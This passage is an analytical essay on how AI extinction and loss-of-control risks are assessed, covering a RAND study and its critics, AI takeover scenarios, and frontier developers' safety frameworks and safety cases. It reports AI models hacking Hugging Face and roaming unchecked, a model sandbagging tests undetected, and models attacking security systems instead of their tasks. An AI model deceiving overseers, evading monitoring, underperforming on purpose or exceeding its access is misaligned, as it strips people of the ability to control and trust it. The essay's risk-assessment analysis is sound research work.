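The search was still worth doing because the team had to specify what an AI would need to accomplish, which turned a general fear into a set of obstacles that other people can examine.

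### Four capabilities

The team concluded that an AI could not cause extinction without all of these:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

The last is included because an AI that killed most people would also kill the people who keep its power stations and data centres running. If that happened today, the infrastructure would almost certainly shut down before the AI could pursue the survivors.

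This chain of conditions protects people only if each one is necessary. The easiest to dispute is the objective of causing extinction. Humans have driven many animals extinct by hunting them and clearing their habitat, mostly without intending to. An AI that remade much of the planet for some other purpose might do the same to people. The RAND team could answer that humans are far more numerous and adaptable than those animals, and that extinction was plausible in their scenarios only if someone deliberately sought it. That answer is persuasive for the scenarios they studied but may not hold for others. A person could also supply the objective and use an AI to pursue it.

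Independence from human maintainers may matter less at the start than at the end, because an AI could get people to maintain it for years through deception, payment or coercion while it acquired machines to replace them.

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon expected such threats mostly to develop slowly, which would give people time to notice and respond. This is one of their better reasons for optimism, but an AI with all four capabilities on their list would be good at avoiding detection, so slow progress would not guarantee early warning. People might also notice too late, since the gases in the geoengineering scenario can stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years.

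The four capabilities suggest what to monitor. A government could track how much critical infrastructure AI systems control, how long automated facilities can run without people, and how well AI systems deceive the people testing them. But another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no agreed set of indicators for loss of control, even though warning signs had begun to appear. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), including Moon, derived three indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. This approach is attractive because an ecologist can often tell that an invasive species is spreading without predicting what any one animal will do.

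### Listing the options of a more capable agent

A month after the report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) called the report's main conclusion "vastly overconfident" in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Observatory objected that the RAND team had given no reason why a future AI should confine itself to three fields. It thought the team had in effect tried to predict the choices of something much smarter than themselves.

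The complaint about the list is correct. The team chose these three because people commonly regard them as existential risks. That is a sensible way to begin, but it does not show that the list is complete, and examining these three cannot rule out a fourth.

One reply is that the team's main reasons do not depend on which weapon is used. Any physical method would have to reach billions of people spread over every continent, some of whom would hide, move or adapt. Because this argument starts from what extinction would require, it covers methods nobody has listed, much as the cosmic-ray argument covers particles nobody has named. It shows that extinction would be difficult by any method, but it does not establish how difficult.

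Another reply is that the laws of nature bind any agent. However intelligent an AI is, it can't create energy, send a signal faster than light or build a factory without materials. A commenter on the Observatory's essay similarly argued that even a rogue superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked the critics for a counterexample. The request is fair, because the claim that a smarter agent will think of something can't be falsified. But people have good reasons not to publish a detailed plan for killing everyone, so the absence of a published counterexample is weaker evidence than it would be in mathematics.

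Physics also gives less protection here than it did against atmospheric ignition, which it prevents regardless of anyone's intentions. The RAND team found no such barrier to human extinction, and found that physics permits it in the geoengineering scenario. The obstacle was the difficulty of organising and hiding the work, which is a capability limit.

A chess beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's next move, but can be certain that a bishop will never leave squares of its own colour. The beginner will still lose, because the rules exclude some moves but leave a great many. Similarly, a bound on what a superintelligent AI could do would have to cover everything the known rules still allow. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage in one respect, because chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI would start with whatever people had allowed it to control, and even a beginner can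 beat a grandmaster if given enough extra pieces.

### Losing control without dying out

The Observatory's most important objection is that an AI would not need to kill everyone, or nearly everyone, to take power. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people and after which a country of nine million surrendered:

1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

The same proportion of today's population would be about a million people. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

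The percentage of the population killed is a poor guide to whether a country will surrender. The bombing came on the fifth day of a ground invasion, so the Dutch surrendered to an invading army as well as to the bombers. A few months later, German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians, over six times the proportion killed in the Netherlands, and Britain did not surrender. Allies outside the Netherlands also eventually drove the occupiers out, but there would be no outside allies if an AI took over the whole world.

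The general point does not depend on the percentage. Conquerors usually want obedience, and they get it by destroying the ability to resist. The commenter who asked for a counterexample also objected that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. That is true, and RAND was entitled to ask a narrow question. But the possibility of conquest also affects the answer to that question, because numbers, dispersal and adaptability protect people who are free to hide, move and grow food. People living under an AI's permanent control might not be free to do any of these things, and a slowly developing threat would no longer give them time to respond.

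The RAND conditions do include part of this. An AI that controlled key physical systems, deceived people and could manage without them would already be well on its way to taking control. So the disagreement is partly about the order of events. The RAND team mostly imagined an AI attacking a humanity that could still fight back, whereas the Observatory imagines that the fight would already be over.

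AI might cause human extinction without a fight. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects that AI could disempower people gradually, and considers disempowerment followed by extinction more likely than not without a change of course. This is an expert's judgment, and the essay gives no calculation to support it, but an analysis of weapons would miss this route to extinction.

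Judging risks only by whether they could cause extinction also obscures less extreme harm. The Observatory points out that the report treated as serious the risk that AI might lead to nuclear war by deceiving decision-makers or by gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems. The report did not count these as extinction risks because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A government deciding how carefully to protect its nuclear command systems should give very little weight to whether the last few million people would survive.

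### Could anyone respond in time?

Slow development can save people only if they can do something effective once they notice the danger. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked for emergency measures against an AI that had already spread around the world and found none likely to be reliable. Shutting down the internet, for example, would disrupt essential services everywhere and probably not stop the AI completely.

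Vermeer considered only technical measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach. The study excluded negotiation, deterrence and cutting power to particular data centres. It therefore does not prove that a rogue AI would be unstoppable, but it weakens the reassurance in the May report. Vermeer concluded from this result that preventing such an emergency matters most.

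RAND also ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that many participants thought current capabilities would be insufficient and an effective response might be nearly impossible. This pessimism is partly a result of the scenario, which started with the AI already widely spread. A more informative result is that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. A real government might lose much of its warning time working out who was attacking.

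Some people at RAND are more hopeful about defences prepared in advance. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* responds to a later RAND paper that envisages practical safeguards for American infrastructure against a future superintelligence. The response notes that such defences, if they worked, would protect people from a malicious user's AI and from one that had escaped its developer's control. But it is far from certain that they would work. As of September 2026, researchers did not know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

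### What has changed since May 2025

The four conditions are capability limits, so RAND's verdict may no longer hold as AI systems improve. The clearest advance since the verdict is in their ability to break into computer systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of US Congressman Ted Lieu, describes how OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and operated on the internet unchecked for four days. They also used exposed logins to enter at least four other services.

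This is relevant to two of the conditions. Breaking into networked services is a step towards controlling physical systems that depend on them, though a website is much easier to break into than a well-protected industrial plant. Remaining at large for four days is also some evidence of an ability to avoid being stopped, but weak monitoring could explain it just as well as skilful concealment.

There is less evidence that AI is becoming able to operate without people. In a paper on combining advanced AI with robotics, RAND urged policymakers to act before the technologies are fully deployed, which implies that full deployment had not yet happened. The Observatory thinks that generally capable robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire people in the meantime. Hired people could do much of the early work, but an AI that outlasted humanity would have to operate without them.

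The incidents show that AI agents can pursue a goal by means their developers did not authorise, but breaking into a company's servers is very far from trying to exterminate a species, and they are no evidence that any AI system has that objective. Progress towards the other three conditions tends to be gradual and partly measurable, whereas an AI's objective could change with a single training run or a single malicious user. People should therefore be least willing to rely on the objective condition remaining unmet.

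According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out in February, before the incidents that Lieu's office described in August. One successful break-in doesn't overturn the report's conclusion, but it does involve access to real-world systems, one of the capabilities the report lists, so the conclusion needs checking again.

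### The case against halting AI

Vermeer concluded in Scientific American that the possibility of extinction does not justify halting AI development. Halting would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits, but they care a great deal, and Vermeer would not give up those benefits to avoid a catastrophe that is possible but highly uncertain. Later RAND work takes the same attitude. For example, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to avoid disaster on the way to human-level AI without restricting the pace of progress.

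The benefits do explain why the same words, "cannot rule out", led to such different advice about AI and mirror bacteria. Society would lose fairly little by never making a mirror bacterium, since chemists can produce most of the useful molecules without one, but it would lose far more by giving up advanced AI.

But the conclusion depends on a comparison that the RAND team did not make. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. At 1%, with eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives. AI would have to save a million lives a year for 80 years to match that, which is conceivable. At 10%, it would have to save ten million a year, and counting future generations would raise the requirement enormously. The case against halting therefore depends heavily on the probability of extinction, which a search for counterexamples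 cannot provide.

A halt also need not be permanent. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence only until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely. Such a pause would delay some benefits but leave existing AI systems in use. The stronger objection is that some countries or companies might not observe the pause, but that is a different argument from Vermeer's.

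The Observatory is unfair to describe the RAND position as "wait and see", because Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety research. The first three would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone. Only the research would help against a method the RAND team didn't list.

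## How AI developers and governments decide which pathways to take seriously

RAND's researchers had to choose which methods of extinction to examine. AI developers face a similar choice because they cannot test a new model for every harm anyone has imagined. Several have published the rules they use, and California law now requires the largest developers to publish theirs.

The most explicit rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if the harm it might cause is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These five criteria draw partly on an earlier framework from Meta. In 2025 OpenAI tracked three areas that met them: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

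### Five tests

OpenAI counts a harm as plausible if someone can identify a causal path by which advanced AI would lead to it. This standard is easy to meet because it doesn't require showing how likely that path is. Teller's worry in 1942 that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere would have met it.

A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's list can therefore include many disasters that fall outside RAND's question about extinction.

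OpenAI counts a harm as net new only if that kind of attacker could not have caused it at that scale and cost with the tools available around 2021. The fixed date keeps small increases in risk from going unnoticed as they accumulate. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, ten releases that each made an attack 10% easier would all look harmless, though together they would make it about 2.6 times easier (1.1¹⁰). The harm must also be felt immediately or be infeasible to repair.

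A harm is measurable if OpenAI can test models for capabilities that closely track it. This depends on the state of testing and has little to do with how dangerous the harm is, so even a likely and enormous harm could fail to qualify as measurable. OpenAI classes some harms that don't qualify as "research categories", which it studies but doesn't measure at each major release. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to underperform deliberately in tests.

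OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to that list in 2025, saying that a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, and that much of the necessary information is classified, so nobody outside government can fully study the danger. The need for fissile material is a physical limit, since a nuclear explosion is impossible without it. The difficulty of obtaining it is a capability limit. Secrecy explains why a company can't measure the danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

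OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, writing that it did not fit the criteria and that usage rules and investigations of misuse would deal with it. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. It probably fails more than one, because propaganda usually works slowly and is hard to link to a specific number of deaths.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area it tracks. A model that reaches High would significantly increase an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical would create an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards during development as well.

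OpenAI was still using the 2025 wording of the Critical threshold when it classified a model called Astra in September 2026. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. It had also added a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets a much lower bar for severity and counts a single incident if it causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

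### The same danger through other filters

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, names four capabilities that call for stronger protection. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The others are sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research in sensitive fields. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months and state in it how it chose which threats to assess. Because the policy sets no fixed test for that choice, the company can adapt quickly, but outsiders have no set standard to hold it to.

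Companies that track the same pathway can set very different thresholds. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. One of Anthropic's is whether progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, so a year at double speed multiplies it by 9², or 81. At five times the normal speed, the increase would be 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. Both companies have an alternative test based on whether AI could do their researchers' work, which might give an earlier warning.

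Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow each one. It added harmful manipulation to the framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible harms to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and consider which of them the model could cause. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios and estimate its probability and severity. Under the code, speed and irreversibility make a risk more serious, whereas OpenAI's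 filter excludes any harm that is neither fast nor irreversible.

The code led OpenAI to address manipulation in its documents again, but only in outline. A regulator's requirement to consider a danger doesn't give a company a way to measure it. OpenAI sets out three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

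### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

Until 2025, OpenAI considered its models safe in the tracked areas mainly because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. A safety case can turn this reasoning into a structured argument. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for one about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways someone could use the model to cause serious harm. It then picks proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could help with the real attack, and has testers try to get the model to complete them. If the model fails even with the best available tools and prompting, the developer concludes that the model can't help with the attack.

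Every step can go wrong. The list may omit a route to harm, an attacker may not need the skill that a proxy task measures, and the testers may be less resourceful than an attacker. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to draw out a model's full capabilities as a common feature of such policies, but nobody can be sure they have succeeded. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

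A safety case that argues a model is incapable of causing harm needs an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and failed tests provide only a weak one. Suppose a model fails a task in 300 independent attempts. The 3/N rule then limits its success rate to about 1% with 95% confidence, but at that rate an attacker who tried 1,000 times would expect ten successes. The attacker may also have better methods than the testers, in which case the limit doesn't apply. An inability argument is therefore convincing mainly when a model is far below the threshold, and it depends more on judgment as models get closer. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

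One response is to assume the worst. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule it out.

Models may also learn to hide what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could strategically underperform without detection when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found this under adversarial conditions, and in other tests Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor. But an inability argument depends on a model's failure showing that it can't do the task, and failure is weaker evidence of that when the model is able to fail on purpose.

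Even a sound inability argument holds only for one model, used with the tools and techniques that existed when it was tested. A new model needs a new argument, and an old model may need one too if users find better ways to get results from it. The physics of atmospheric ignition doesn't change in this way, since nitrogen is no easier to fuse now than it was in 1946, and better bomb design won't make it easier.

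OpenAI's record on cybersecurity shows how quickly a developer's assessment of a pathway can change. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but warned that this would soon change. OpenAI later recalled that by June its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

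The change took sixteen and a half months. The original statement may well have been correct, but it was about the models of April 2025. OpenAI has also misjudged a model it already had. It did not monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

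Once a model is capable enough, a developer has to argue that people can't misuse it and that it won't do harm by itself. The evidence for such claims is statistical. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make twenty independent attempts at Astra's rate, the chance that at least one would succeed is

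1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also relies on automated filters and on monitoring of suspicious accounts. Still, refusals give much less protection than inability would. In another test, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol did so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but zero attacks in N trials supports only an upper bound of about 3/N on the attack rate, and only for situations that resemble the test.

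OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

### Putting numbers on the steps

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident at a nuclear power station by listing the sequences of failures that could cause one and giving each step a probability. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues propose a version of this method for AI systems. Assessors trace paths from a system's features to harm in society, place each path in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This record is probably the most useful part, since a critic can use it to dispute one step without rejecting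 the whole assessment. But AI assessors have almost no failure records for most steps, unlike nuclear engineers, who have long records for pumps and valves, so the assessors choose bands largely by expert judgment.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, dividing each into steps. Experts estimated how an AI's score on a standard test of hacking skill would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. The researchers combined these estimates by repeated random sampling, which gave a range of outcomes instead of a single figure. In the models, AI made attacks more effective overall, for reasons that varied by type of attack.

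One weakness is that some of the "experts" were language models standing in for people. Another is that the tests become less useful over time. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI then built another test from more recently disclosed flaws because it was concerned about contamination, where a model has already seen a test's material in training. When every new model gets full marks, a formula that converts scores into risk gives the same result for all of them.

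The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published an elicitation study on biological risk in July 2025. It asked 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong records for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median specialist said 0.3%. If AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median rose to 1.5%, and with certain safeguards in place it fell back to 0.4%. At face value, the rise means at least

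(0.015 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 1,200

extra expected deaths a year. This is a useful kind of result, because it gives a government some idea of what the safeguards might be worth.

Most of the specialists in the study expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but when the researchers checked, a model released in April 2025 had already reached it. The specialists' conditional estimate may still be good, since judging what a capability would lead to is a different skill from predicting when it will arrive. But the timing forecast is the only one that can be checked, and most of them got it badly wrong.

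Estimates of the total danger vary even more. Axios lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from about 10% to 99.99%, some for extinction and others for less severe outcomes. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20%, said people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI, which he called the "Compton constant", instead of relying on gut feeling. His own estimate was above 90%. He believed Compton's colleagues had calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere before the first bomb test. Tegmark argued that if several companies did the calculation and agreed, the result would create the political will for international safety rules.

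The estimate drew on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which Tegmark wrote with three colleagues at MIT. They studied whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, using games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it. They rated both sides on the Elo scale from chess, where a player who is 400 points weaker has expected odds of

1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11 ≈ 9%

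When the supervising AI was 400 points weaker in general ability than the AI it supervised, it succeeded between about 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game, even with the best arrangement of intermediate supervisors found. Its success rate fell as the systems became stronger.

These measurements are a reason to doubt one popular plan for controlling advanced AI. Getting from them to a 90% chance of losing control requires assuming that the games resemble real supervision, that the trend continues far beyond any system the team tested, that people have no other effective protection, and that a badly supervised AI would try to escape. The experiments provide little evidence on the last two assumptions.

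Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already objected to this kind of estimate in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that forecasters have no similar past events to extrapolate from, and no theory connecting an AI system's design to global catastrophe that would let them calculate a probability as physicists do. They concluded that estimates made without either basis are feelings expressed as numbers.

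The comparison with Los Alamos supports their objection. The physicists there had a well-tested theory to calculate from, but their report still gave no probability of catastrophe. Tegmark is asking companies to repeat the calculation of such a probability, but as far as anyone knows, nobody calculated one for the atomic bomb.

The exercise can still be useful, because a company that had to publish a calculation would have to state its assumptions, and others could challenge them one at a time, as Finney challenged Freitas's figure for waste heat. But readers may remember the percentage and forget the assumptions, as happened with Compton's number.

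### Too speculative, or too hard to measure

Narayanan and Kapoor object that speculative dangers get too much weight. A government that accepts a guess of 10% may restrict a useful technology for no good reason. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun also regards all such figures as wild guesses, and told Axios that doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Others complain that developers ignore whatever they can't measure. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's rules apply only to named dangers that meet every one of its criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over a set of changes that included removing persuasion from the framework, though several praised the clearer categories and the new attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

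OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its tracked areas as those with "mature evaluations". A doubtful pathway with a good test may therefore get more attention than a more likely one without a test. Requiring measurability is reasonable when deciding what to test before each release, because a test that measures nothing wastes time and may give false comfort, but the lack of a good test is a poor reason to think a danger is small. Putting untracked dangers in research categories is a sensible compromise if OpenAI does the research, but the framework sets no date by which the company must start tracking a danger or drop it.

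The loss of control that worried RAND's critics is hard to classify. A gradual loss would not be instantaneous, so it would have to qualify as irremediable, and nobody knows in advance whether people could regain control. OpenAI tracks one possible cause, AI that improves itself, but still calls its tiers for other kinds of loss of control "exploratory".

Competition can also weaken a developer's safety commitments. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if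 a careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. That argument has some force, but every company could use it at the same time to justify continuing.

### Checking an argument with parts missing

The biologists who warned about mirror life published their analysis at length, partly because nobody could soon use it to create mirror life. AI developers, by contrast, assess models that already exist, so a detailed account of how one could cause harm might help someone cause it. OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results for each risk area it tracks and its reasons for releasing a model, but it may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property.

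The second reason is harder for outsiders to accept, because a company could use it to hide a weak argument. The Dukakis Institute, an American policy institute, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra that were against its own interest, but also points out that OpenAI defined the scale and its "Critical" threshold and did the assessment itself. Who does this work is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

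Anthropic has the more detailed procedure for outside review. It acknowledges each redaction and tries to explain it briefly. Outside reviewers receive a version with redactions only for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not reveal the hidden material, but they can say whether they accept the reasons for hiding it and whether any of it matters to their disagreements with the company. This last statement helps ordinary readers most, because if a reviewer disputes a conclusion and says the redactions don't affect the dispute, readers can follow the argument from the public text.

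Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their success must not depend entirely on companies like it. Kent wanted much the same for colliders. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the choice. Review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company's own leaders or overseers judge the report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees also see the full version and can report problems, which is a real check, though they all work for the company.

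Under the EU's code of practice, developers give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, but may give the public only summaries. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but this doesn't help with a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not released.

A published safety argument also needs to state how sure its makers are. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, but complains that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a reviewer can't check that without knowing what is sufficient. The framework also leaves out the chance that the safety argument itself is flawed, which Ord and colleagues wanted collider reviews to include.

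Even a reviewer who can read the entire AI risk report can check only the pathways the developer listed. Omitting a pathway is the same kind of error as omitting a reaction from the Castle Bravo yield calculation, and it is harder to find when only a few reviewers can read the full list.
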